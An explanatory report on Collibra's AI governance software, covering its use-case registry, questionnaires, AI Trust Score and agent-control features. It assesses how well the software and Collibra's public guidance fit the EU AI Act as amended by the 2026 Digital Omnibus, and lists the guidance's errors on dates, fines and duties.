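# Collibra's AI governance software and the EU AI Act

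## What does the EU AI Act ask of companies, and by when?

Collibra is a data-governance company founded in Brussels and based in New York. Its software lists a company's AI systems, runs questionnaires on them and records approvals. Collibra markets the software as a way to comply with the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Whether it can do that depends first on what the law requires, and the law changed a good deal in July 2026.

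The original Act is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages over the following three years. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the most demanding part of the Act by a year or more. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's marked-up copy of the full amended law and has no official standing.

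### Providers and deployers

A company's obligations under the Act depend on its role with respect to each AI system. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its authority in its professional activity. The Act covers any provider that sells into the EU, wherever it is based, and it also covers foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use what the system produces.

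A company can be both provider and deployer, even of a single system. A bank that buys a tool to screen job applicants is the tool's deployer. If the bank also builds its own model to score loan applicants, it is both provider and deployer of that model, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use.

A deployer can also become a provider without writing any code. Under Article 25, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must then help the new one. Under the Omnibus, that help can include sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider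 owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Vendors have good reason to put that restriction in their terms, so a company that repurposes a bought tool may have a provider's duties without the documentation it needs to meet them.

Chapter V of the Act sets separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A business that builds a product on someone else's model is the provider of that product, but usually not of the model.

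### The four tiers and the articles behind them

Popular accounts of the Act sort AI systems into four tiers of risk: prohibited, high, limited and minimal. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, which include social scoring, scraping images from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Article 6 and Annexes I and III cover high-risk systems.

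"Limited risk", which is not a class in the Act itself, refers to systems covered by the transparency duties in Article 50. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. Deployers' duties include disclosing deepfakes. "Minimal risk" covers all remaining systems, such as spam filters. For these, Article 95 only encourages voluntary codes of conduct, though the Article 4 duty to promote AI literacy among staff applies to providers and deployers of every AI system.

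An AI system can belong to more than one level of the four-level pyramid used to illustrate the Act's risk categories. For example, a chatbot that interviews job candidates can be high-risk under Article 6 and also subject to the Article 50 disclosure requirement. The pyramid does not include general-purpose models.

### How to tell whether a system is high-risk

The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs an online help desk for the Act. *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the help desk's checklist, begins with two questions. The first is whether the software is legally an AI system, meaning a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The second is what the software is intended to do. The provider defines this intended purpose in its instructions, technical documentation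 and sales material, so a brochure that advertises a text-analysis tool for use in hiring can help make the tool high-risk.

**Regulated products.** Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts. Under the Omnibus, a feature used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that only shortens the wait for a lift is not a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside cars, trains and aircraft. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products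 in that section, and the requirements for high-risk AI are to be applied to manufacturers through each sector's own rules.

**Listed uses.** Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
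- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The entries most likely to apply to an ordinary company cover recruitment, promotion and dismissal decisions, staff monitoring, credit scoring of individuals, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The entries are specific, and the one on credit scoring, for example, expressly excludes the detection of financial fraud.

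**The exemption.** A system with a listed use still escapes under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It qualifies by meeting any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
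- it does preparatory work for an assessment that falls under Annex III

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, so none of the four grounds for exemption applies. EU data protection law defines profiling, roughly, as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. A program that converts CVs into a standard format can probably still qualify for the exemption, but one that scores the applicants almost certainly cannot. This narrows the exemption considerably, because much of what companies want from AI in hiring, lending and insurance is scoring.

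A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must give that document to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in a public EU database. The final Omnibus text kept this requirement but shortened the registration form, removing the summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available. The form still includes the provider's identity, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition the provider relies on. The public can no longer see the provider's reasoning, which is recorded in full only in the internal document.

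The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks and data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and provide for human oversight, accuracy and security. It must also complete a conformity assessment before the system is sold or used. Deployers must follow the system's instructions, assign people to oversee it and monitor how it works.

The Commission was due to publish guidance on all this, with worked examples, by 2 February 2026, but missed the date. According to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, it published a draft on 19 May 2026, with a consultation open until 23 July and a final version due by the end of the year. On 8 September the Commission's help desk was still referring to "draft Guidelines", so anyone classifying systems in December 2026 will need to check whether the final text is out. The draft came out seven weeks before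 the legislators signed the Omnibus, so its treatment of safety components needs to be checked against the Act's new wording.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) will not become law even when final, because the Commission describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by a compliance vendor, predicts that national authorities will still start from the guidelines, so a company that departs from them will need to document its reasons. The vendor has an interest in that conclusion, but it is probably right, because Article 99 already requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account in their rules on penalties and enforcement.

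### What applies, and from when

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for listed uses, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for regulated products, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It attributed both delays to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions (Article 5) and the AI literacy duty (Article 4) |
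| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; most rules on penalties |
| 27 July 2026 | The softer version of the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties (Article 50); the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
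| 2 August 2027 | End of the grace period for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the regulated products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | End of the grace period for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Many summaries of the AI literacy duty still give its original version, which required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Under the amended article, companies must instead take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A company that has done nothing about training is still in breach.

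A provider breaks the two new bans only if its system is meant to produce the banned material, or if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce it.

For many companies, the most important date will be when a system first reached the market. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Omnibus made this rule more generous. According to recital 39, once a provider has lawfully sold a single copy of a given type and model, it can keep selling copies without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. The article covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so customers benefit too. A credit-scoring system that went into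 service in November 2027 and never changed could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

Few AI products stay unchanged for long, and a system that was exempt because it was already on the market must meet the full set of duties, including conformity assessment, once its design changes significantly. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply even to exempt systems. Systems intended for use by public bodies must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they have changed. A company that wants to rely on the exemption will have to show when its system first went on the market and how its design has changed since.

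### Fines and enforcement

Article 99 sets three ceilings, each a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

- €35 million or 7% for breaking a prohibition
- €15 million or 3% for breaching most duties of providers and deployers, including the transparency duties
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request

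For a group with €2 billion in turnover, the first two maximum fines come to €140 million and €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000 for a prohibited practice. The Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. Article 99 does not list the literacy duty, so any penalty for neglecting it is left largely to national law.

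National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act's requirements, including those for most high-risk systems. For banks and insurers that use AI in their regulated business, the authority is normally their financial supervisor. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models and can fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

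The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The first group has exceptions, including regulated products and critical infrastructure. For the systems it supervises, the Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also fine breaches that Article 99 does not list, so these companies could be fined €15 million even for breaching the literacy duty. National authorities still supervise a manufacturer that buys an AI assistant from such a company, and a start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model.

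It is hard to tell from the law whether these bodies will have enough staff. The Omnibus calls for the AI Office to have "adequate resources" and enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it sets no staffing number and leaves funding to the ordinary budget procedure. Some member states were late in setting up their authorities. The Commission must report on the Office's powers and resources by 2 August 2028, eight months after the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply.

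## How does Collibra's software record and assess an AI system?

Collibra's main product is a data catalogue, a searchable record of what data a company holds, where it comes from and who is responsible for it. Collibra moved to New York in 2015 and claims more than 700 customers, including 78 of the Fortune 500 (Stan, 2026, *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance*). Its AI product uses the same catalogue, so the record of an AI system can link directly to the records of the data behind it.

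### From AI Governance to AI Command Center

The product began as a beta in February 2024. According to the manual, Collibra's *AI Governance* (2024), a company registered each use of AI and filled in a single questionnaire about its business purpose, models, data and any product names that needed a trademark check. Collibra (2024) announced general availability on 10 April. Collibra's *Release 2024.11* (2024) introduced the EU AI Act Assessment, a questionnaire on whether the Act applies to a given use of AI. Collibra (2025) publicised it the following January.

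Collibra launched AI Command Center on 6 May 2026 in partnership with Giskard, a startup that tests large language models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Collibra's *AI Command Center overview* calls the product's core features, roles and assessment steps "nearly identical" to those of the earlier product. The layout changed more, with a single registry replacing five separate tabs. AI Command Center also has one dashboard for business oversight and another for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Collibra still publishes documentation under both product names, often with the same text.

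### Registering a use of AI

The basic record is the AI use case, which covers one purpose for which a company uses AI. Models and agents have their own records, and a use case links to the ones it relies on.

A bank that has built a model to score loan applicants might register loan scoring as a use case. According to Collibra, the bank needs to enter only a name, a description, an owner and a domain, which is the part of the catalogue that will hold the record. Collibra's *Register an AI use case via the AI Command Center UI* also lists a field for the type of record.

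Collibra keeps the form short because it considers registration the biggest hurdle for business staff and wants them to work out the details later with colleagues. This is a sensible way to get people to report their AI projects, but it also means an inventory can list hundreds of systems that nobody has assessed.

In AI Governance, registration automatically opens the first questionnaire as a draft and assigns it to the owner. In AI Command Center, the owner starts it manually, according to Collibra's instructions. In both products, the record has a "lifecycle tracker" that shows the project's current stage and the questionnaires due at that stage. Companies can change the stages and replace the standard registration form with their own procedure.

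### What the software can find by itself

Developers often build AI without telling a governance team, so the software can also scan the platforms where they work. Collibra supports eight integrations: Amazon SageMaker, Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure ML and Azure AI Foundry, Google's Vertex AI, SAP AI Core, MLflow and Databricks Unity Catalog.

Collibra's *Product innovations*, a web page on new features, lists automated tracing for Snowflake Cortex AI. For other platforms, customers can write their own integration in Python. Collibra also has a command-line tool that detects AI during development.

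The scans identify models and agents, but someone still has to enter the use case. A scan of the bank's platform might find a model called "risk_v3" without showing that loan officers use it to reject applicants. This is a serious limit under the AI Act, because a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III.

Staff must also register any AI that runs outside the connected platforms. This would often include a recruitment tool rented from a software vendor, even though recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk areas. A scan may import the name of a model's owner from the source platform, but that person does not count as the owner in Collibra until someone assigns them the role there.

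### The four default questionnaires

Every new use case comes with four questionnaires, which Collibra calls assessments:

- **Business Context** covers the problem to solve, the expected value, the cost, the executive sponsor and the need for human oversight.
- **Data and AI Models** covers the training, input and output data, where the company stores them, which models it uses and how it will monitor them.
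- **Legal and Ethics** covers relevant policies and regulations, privacy, intellectual property, ethical risks and automated decisions about individuals.
- **Risks and Safeguards** covers operational and security risks and protective measures, and ends with an overall risk rating of low, medium or high.

Collibra recommends starting with Business Context, moving on to Data and AI Models, and then working on the other two in parallel. Models have three questionnaires of their own, two of which appear only when the model reaches the "Under Review" stage. Agents have one questionnaire, based on AIUC-1, a standard for the safe use of AI agents in companies.

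Some answers create links between records. If the bank's staff select the loan-scoring model in the Data and AI Models questionnaire, the software links that model to the use case. The software has separate links for the system's training data, inputs and outputs. If the bank later finds errors in a table of past loans, it can look up which use cases depend on that table, provided someone entered the links.

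### Review and approval

The owner of a questionnaire completes it with help from legal, privacy and data staff, then clicks "Submit for Review". If the template requires a review, the software creates a review record and sends a task to the Business Steward, the person responsible for the domain, who approves or rejects the questionnaire.

The steward approves a set of answers, and no step in this procedure tests the model. In Collibra's walk-through, a Business Steward also registers the use case. A company that wants an independent check therefore has to assign registration and approval to different people or add sign-offs, which the software allows.

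After approval, the software copies some of the questionnaire answers onto the use case's main page, which Collibra intends as a "single source of truth". Collibra's *AI Governance* lists, question by question, what the software copies. Oddly, the omissions include the answers to a question in Data and AI Models about social scoring, which Article 5 of the Act prohibits, and one in Legal and Ethics about whether the system will make automated decisions about individuals. Both answers remain in the completed questionnaires, which the main page links to, but a colleague who reads only the main page will miss them. Customers can fix this by copying a template and choosing which answers to transfer, as Collibra's *Collaborative assessment features* explains.

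### The EU AI Act Assessment

Collibra supplies the EU AI Act Assessment to determine whether the AI Act applies, but does not attach it to new use cases by default. Collibra's *About the AI Command Center assessments* and *About the AI Governance assessments* both omit it from their lists of defaults. None of the four default questionnaires is designed to make that determination. Unless an administrator adds the EU AI Act Assessment to the defaults, someone has to remember to start it for each use case.

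According to a Collibra blog post, the tool determines which of the Act's requirements apply based on the category of AI system, the user's role with respect to it, and the system's nature and purpose. These inputs are sensible because a company's duties mostly depend on them. For the bank's loan-scoring model, the correct result would be that the bank is both provider and deployer of a high-risk system.

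Collibra's marketing claims more than its technical documentation does. *Beyond technology*, a Collibra post about the release that introduced the questionnaire, advertised "automated compliance checks". The aim stated in the documentation is only to help users "determine the applicability" of the Act to a proposed use case. A company that learns the Act applies still has to meet its requirements.

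Outsiders cannot easily judge how accurate the results are. Collibra's question-by-question list covers eight templates but not the EU AI Act Assessment, so it does not show how the tool handles the Article 6(3) exemption or a company with two roles. The software also may not copy the results to the use case's main page, because for this template copying depends on a setting.

The main page shows the overall risk rating from the Risks and Safeguards questionnaire. This rating is separate from the Act's risk category, though the two are easy to confuse. Staff choose the rating themselves after answering questions that are mostly about risks to the business. The bank might reasonably rate its loan-scoring model "low" because the model is reliable and well protected, but it would still be high-risk under the Act. A compliance officer who filters the inventory for "high" ratings therefore won't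 get a list of the company's high-risk systems.

### Deadlines and changes in the law

Collibra's overview of AI Command Center lists no feature that tracks legal deadlines, such as the start of the high-risk rules. The closest feature in the documentation is a field in the 2024 beta called "Legal Approval Renewal Date", which holds the date when a company plans to review its own approval of a use case. A customer could have based that date on the Act's timetable, but would have had to correct it by hand when the Omnibus changed the timetable.

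The assessments' documentation does not describe automatic updates when the law changes either. Collibra says customers cannot edit its original templates but can copy a template and edit the copy. A customer that uses the original EU AI Act Assessment therefore depends on Collibra to revise it, while one that uses its own copy has to do the legal work itself.

Collibra released the questionnaire in 2024, long before the Omnibus changed the rules for regulated products. The template's description has not changed since then and does not specify which version of the Act the template follows, so customers will have to ask Collibra. Manufacturers in particular may need to repeat assessments they completed before July 2026.

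### The AI Trust Score

The software also gives each use case, model and agent an AI Trust Score from 0 to 100. Collibra's *AI trust score* sets out the calculation, which is a weighted average. Each factor *i* has a score *sᵢ* between 0 and 100 and a weight *wᵢ* that the customer can change:

AI Trust Score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

For a use case there are five factors:

| Factor | How the software scores it |
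|---|---|
| Documentation | 100 if the record has an owner, a description and a link to a model or agent; 60 for two of these, 40 for one, 0 for none |
| Data assets | 100 if the record links to at least one data record; otherwise 0 |
| Lifecycle progress | The share of stages reached, so 75 at the third of four stages |
| Linked technology assets | The average AI Trust Score of the linked models and agents; 0 if there are none |
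| Risk rating | 100 for low, 50 for medium, 10 for high, 0 if nobody has set a rating |

Suppose the bank's loan-scoring record has full documentation and a link to its data. The project is at the third of four stages, the linked model has a score of 100, and staff have rated the overall risk as medium. The five factor scores are then 100, 100, 75, 100 and 50. With equal weights, the AI Trust Score is 425 ÷ 5 = 85. If the bank counts the risk rating double, the score falls to 475 ÷ 6, or about 79. A weight of zero removes the risk rating from the calculation, which raises the score to 375 ÷ 4, or about 94.

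The bank's AI is the same in all three cases. According to Collibra's *Edit the AI Trust Score settings*, administrators also decide which scores appear in red, orange or green, so the same system could be marked green at one company and orange at another.

Another weakness of the risk rating is that the person who fills in the questionnaire chooses it. With equal weights, the bank's score would be 95 with a low rating, 77 with a high one and 75 with none. Compared with skipping the question, an honest "high" therefore adds only two points and an understated "low" adds twenty. Staff can also gain points by moving a project to its next stage. Collibra's *Interpreting and improving the AI trust score of an asset* warns customers against doing this early just to raise the score.

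Models and agents have somewhat different factors. One of them, data integrity, depends partly on someone having recorded whether the input data contains personal information. According to Collibra's guidance to users, both "true" and "false" count, so a company gets credit for checking its data regardless of what it finds.

For agents, the score can also include the share of monitoring checks that the agent passed over the previous seven days. This is the only factor based directly on how an AI system behaves in use, but the software leaves it out when there is no monitoring data. An unmonitored agent version with full marks on the other three factors therefore scores 100. If the company starts monitoring the agent and it passes 60% of the checks, the score drops to 90 when all four factors have equal weight, even though the company now knows more about the agent.

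Collibra presents the score as a guide to the "maturity, safety, and operational health" of AI. For a use case, the score mostly measures how complete the record is and how far the project has advanced. It does not directly account for a model's accuracy or whether the model treats groups of people unfairly. It also leaves out the EU AI Act Assessment, so a use case can score 100 before anyone has checked whether the Act prohibits it or classes it as high-risk.

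### Features still in preview

Some of Collibra's newest features are meant to control AI agents while they work. "Agent Contracts" are machine-readable rules for each agent, which the software generates from a company's policies and compliance documents. "Guardian Agents" compare an agent's actions with those rules and can alert staff or stop an unauthorised action.

Collibra's page of new features lists both under "What's new", with the label "Preview October 2026". The technical documentation lists them as roadmap features in private preview that may change before release. Most customers therefore cannot rely on either yet.

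Two related features are already available. The first lets a company approve the tools its agents may use through MCP, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software, and block calls to any others. The second, Control Tower, continuously checks the records in the catalogue and alerts the right person when one fails a check. It includes ready-made checks for AI governance, which test the company's records about its AI, not the AI itself.

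### The purchase of trail ML

In October 2026 Collibra bought trail ML, a Munich startup founded in 2023. According to Collibra, trail ML's agents identify which rules apply to an AI system and check whether the company's controls are working. The agents cover the AI Act, the international standard ISO 42001 and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. The technology also blocks an AI agent's action if it would break company policy.

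The purchase could fill a gap in Collibra's software. People have to start and fill in Collibra's existing questionnaires, whereas trail ML's assessments run again whenever the underlying evidence changes. If the bank began using its loan-scoring model to set insurance prices as well, a system of this kind might detect the change even if nobody had registered a new use case. But Stan's report does not cover how trail ML updates its rules when the law changes.

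trail ML's agents do not appear to be part of AI Command Center yet. Collibra's overview of the product, as it stood in December 2026, does not mention them, even among the features on the roadmap. It is also unclear how trail ML's blocking technology will fit with Guardian Agents, which Collibra designed to do much the same job.

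## How accurate is Collibra's public guidance on the Act?

Collibra's public guidance gets the outline of the AI Act right but contains errors about dates, fines and the duties of ordinary businesses. Most of these errors make the law look stricter or more urgent than it is. The main exception is a remark about chatbots, which could lead a company to overlook a duty that already applies.

### What Collibra has published

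- Collibra's *The EU AI Act is here. Are you ready?* is an undated introduction to the law. It treats January 2025 as a future deadline, so it is probably from 2024.
- Collibra's *AI and data compliance* (2024), posted on 11 November, is a summary of a webinar with the consultancy Deloitte.
- On 22 January 2025 Collibra announced an ISO certificate, its signature of the EU's AI Pact and the EU AI Act Assessment, all in one post.
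- Collibra's *Pitfall #1*, from 6 February 2025, and Collibra's *Why AI Literacy isn’t optional anymore and what to do about it*, from September 2025, are about staff training. The later post also promotes Collibra's courses with DataCamp, a training company.
- Collibra's *AI regulatory compliance in 2026* (2026) is a guide from the middle of the year that also covers American law.
- Collibra also offers a fact sheet titled *Collibra AI Governance: Staying compliant with the EU AI Act*. It has no date, but it describes the EU AI Act Assessment, which came out in late 2024.

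In February 2025 Collibra also offered readers a report on the Act by Forrester, an outside research firm. The link to that report now leads to Collibra sales material describing the fact sheet.

Collibra makes much the same sales argument each time. It says that fines are large and a company's AI is spread across departments that don't coordinate, so the company should use Collibra to catalogue, assess and monitor all of it in one place. It is reasonable to recommend a catalogue, since nobody can classify a system they don't know about. But in the fact sheet Collibra also promises "adherence to the EU AI Act", which takes much more than a catalogue.

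### What the guidance gets right

Collibra gives the correct top fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the usual four tiers of risk. Its examples of high-risk uses (biometric identification, employment decisions) and minimal-risk uses (spam filters) are sound as general illustrations. It also correctly warns American companies that the Act can apply to them if people in the EU rely on what their AI produces.

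The undated introduction twice tells readers to consult their legal team, and the 2026 guide tells them to confirm the details with counsel. A company that followed this advice would probably catch most of the errors below. The webinar summary and the January 2025 post, which contain the most serious errors, don't include such advice.

### Dates

| Collibra's statement | The law | Effect on a reader |
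|---|---|---|
| The Act has been "in full effect since August, 2024" (January 2025 post) | Under Article 113 the Act entered into force then, but its duties start in stages. None had started when Collibra published the post. | A company may think the high-risk rules already bind it |
| Companies must meet the AI literacy duty "by January 2025" (undated introduction) | Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025 | Almost none: the company prepares a few weeks early |
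| Authorities will enforce the literacy duty from 2 August 2025 (*Pitfall #1*) | Enforcement could begin on 2 August 2026 | The company expects inspections a year too soon |

The claim of "full effect" matters most, because a system's legal position can depend on whether it reached the market before the relevant rules began to apply. A company that takes August 2024 as the cut-off would assume that a recruitment tool launched in 2025 does not qualify for the relief given to older systems, but the cut-off for such a tool is 2 December 2027. Collibra also contradicts itself, since the same post refers to the Act's "full enforcement in 2026".

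Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025) confirms the 2026 enforcement date for AI literacy. It adds that the Commission had raised, but not answered, the question of whether authorities could penalise failures dating back to February 2025. A company that did nothing until enforcement began may therefore have taken a small risk.

Collibra's introduction also presents as a quotation a requirement that staff be "well-educated about AI", and says the Act doesn't define the phrase, but the phrase isn't in the Act. Article 4 uses "AI literacy", which Article 3 defines, and Collibra quotes a version of that definition in *Pitfall #1*. All three of Collibra's texts on literacy were written before the Omnibus softened the duty. A company that relies on them may spend more on training than the law now requires, but it won't break the law by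 doing so.

### Fines

The January 2025 post lists governance frameworks, monitoring and human oversight as key requirements, then warns of penalties of up to 7% of turnover for failing to meet them. The 7% figure applies only to prohibited practices, and the figure for breaching the high-risk requirements is 3%.

The webinar summary correctly gives the 3% limit on fines for high-risk systems. But it cites the 7% limit straight after describing the rules for general-purpose models, where the limit is also 3%. A company that used Collibra's figures to set its compliance budget could expect a maximum fine more than twice the real one.

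### General-purpose models and virtual assistants

According to the webinar summary, businesses "developing or using general-purpose AI models face even more significant obligations" than those with high-risk systems. This is wrong for businesses that only use such models. Article 53 applies to the model's provider, which must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most powerful models, including testing them and reporting serious incidents.

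A retailer that buys a language model to write product descriptions has none of these duties. If it followed Collibra's guidance, it might try to document training it had no access to. Its obligations depend on how it uses the model, and for product descriptions they may be little more than AI literacy. If it used the same model to rank job applicants, the high-risk rules would matter far more than the rules for general-purpose models.

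The summary also describes the obligations poorly. It lists data governance, technical documentation and risk management throughout the model's lifecycle, which are closer to the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 11.

The undated introduction also confuses a model with a system built on it. It warns that a virtual assistant for a company's product "could fall under the definition" of a general-purpose model, and could even count as one with systemic risk. Under Recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. An assistant is a system, so the company that builds it is not usually a model provider.

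Collibra's warning is partly right. The Act separately defines a "general-purpose AI system" as one that is built on a general-purpose AI model and can serve many purposes, and some assistants fit that definition. A company that heavily retrains a model could also become the provider of the modified version, although recital 109 limits its duties to the modification. A systemic-risk classification is much less likely. Article 51 presumes that a model has the capabilities required for that classification if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, far more than a company needs to add an assistant to its website. A product team that took the warning literally might drop a harmless project or pay for legal advice on the wrong chapter of the Act.

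### Chatbots

The webinar summary places chatbots in "the minimal risk category". But since August 2026, Article 50 has required a chatbot's provider to ensure that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A shop that builds its own customer-service chatbot on a bought model is the chatbot's provider, so it can't leave disclosure to the model's supplier.

Collibra made the remark while urging companies to look after their chatbots to protect their reputations, whatever the law requires. That advice is sensible, but a company could keep its chatbot's answers accurate and still fail to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. The 2026 guide correctly lists chatbot disclosure among the Act's duties, but the piece Collibra produced with Deloitte, also on its website, is wrong on this point.

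### Who the Act covers

Collibra's fact sheet describes the Act as a set of standards that "all organizations working with EU citizens must follow". Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's marked-up text reproduces, bases the Act's scope on a link to the EU's market or territory, not on citizenship. A bank in Paris comes under the Act even if every applicant it scores is Brazilian, but a hospital in Chicago does not come under it just because it treats a French tourist.

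Collibra also writes in the introduction that a Japanese carmaker selling cars with AI in the EU is "on the hook". This is only partly true, because most of the high-risk requirements will apply to carmakers through the EU's vehicle rules. A carmaker that planned only for the Act would prepare for the wrong procedure.

### Has Collibra kept up with the Omnibus?

Collibra appears to discuss the Digital Omnibus only in its 2026 guide. The guide describes the postponement of the high-risk rules as provisional and "not yet final", which was accurate when Collibra wrote it. The EU published the final law on 24 July 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported that day in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). By 29 July, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, had explained the main changes. The guide still called the postponement provisional in early December.

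The guide tells readers to check the rules every quarter, but Collibra has not followed this advice itself. The guide leaves out the new dates, so a cautious reader might still prepare for August 2026 and spend money more than a year early. Its failure to mention the two new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 could cost readers more.

Collibra has not corrected the older pages either. The undated introduction still had its January 2025 deadline in November 2026, and the webinar summary still listed chatbots as minimal risk in December. Neither page has a note saying that the law has changed.

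Alation, a rival data-catalogue company, has a similar problem. Its *How To Comply With The EU AI Act* (2026) also describes the Omnibus as awaiting formal adoption, though it does give the new date of 2 December 2027. BigID, another competitor, has kept its guidance current. Its *EU AI Act vs AI Omnibus 2026 deadline* (2026) covers the changes in more detail, including the date of the ban on intimate images.

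### The ISO certificate and the AI Pact

Collibra's chief executive, Felix Van de Maele, also pointed to the company's own credentials, saying that the AI Pact, the ISO certification and the EU AI Act Assessment give organisations "the resources and confidence they need", according to SAPinsider's *Collibra Advances AI Governance with AI Pact, EU AI Act Tool*.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A certificate shows that an auditor found that the organisation has such a management system for the activities within the certificate's scope. Collibra's certificate is some evidence that the company takes care over its own AI, but it does not certify the AI systems that customers record in Collibra's software. Collibra's claim that the certificate "demonstrates that its platform" supports compliance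 goes too far, because the standard covers management systems, not products. The announcement doesn't state the certificate's scope, so customers who care about it should ask Collibra.

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no special status under the Act. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it follows harmonised standards covering them. These are European standards written at the Commission's request, and they have this effect only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to them. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them, and Collibra calls it voluntary in the 2026 guide.

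The closest European equivalent is prEN 18286, a draft standard for the quality management system that Article 17 requires from providers of high-risk AI. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released it for public comment in October 2025. As a draft, it creates no presumption of conformity. BigID's 2026 page still describes the standards for high-risk AI as behind schedule, so a provider should check the Official Journal before relying on this one.

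In 2024, Collibra signed the AI Pact, a voluntary initiative that the European Commission set up to encourage companies to prepare for the Act early. Signatories pledge to adopt an AI governance strategy, promote AI literacy and map, as far as feasible, the systems they provide or use in areas the Act would treat as high-risk. The pledges are not legally binding. The mapping covers the signatory's own systems, so Collibra's signature is not evidence that its software classifies customers' systems correctly.

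### The Harris Poll surveys

Collibra regularly pays The Harris Poll, an American polling company, to survey managers about AI. All respondents to the four surveys below were full-time employees in the United States, at director level or above, who make decisions about data management, privacy or AI.

| Survey | Respondents | Main subject | A reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 307 | US regulation of AI | 76% support federal regulation |
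| February 2025 | 303 | Data privacy and returns on AI | 86% call data privacy a top concern |
| September 2025 | 304 | AI agents | 48% say their organisation is establishing formal AI governance policies |
| February 2026 | 313 | AI spending and oversight | 90% support federal rules on disclosing and documenting high-risk AI |

Each survey has a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points for the full sample, and a wider one for subgroups such as small companies. Collibra's announcements of these four surveys include no results on whether companies are ready for the AI Act. The surveys provide some evidence of American managers' opinions, but very little about compliance in Europe.

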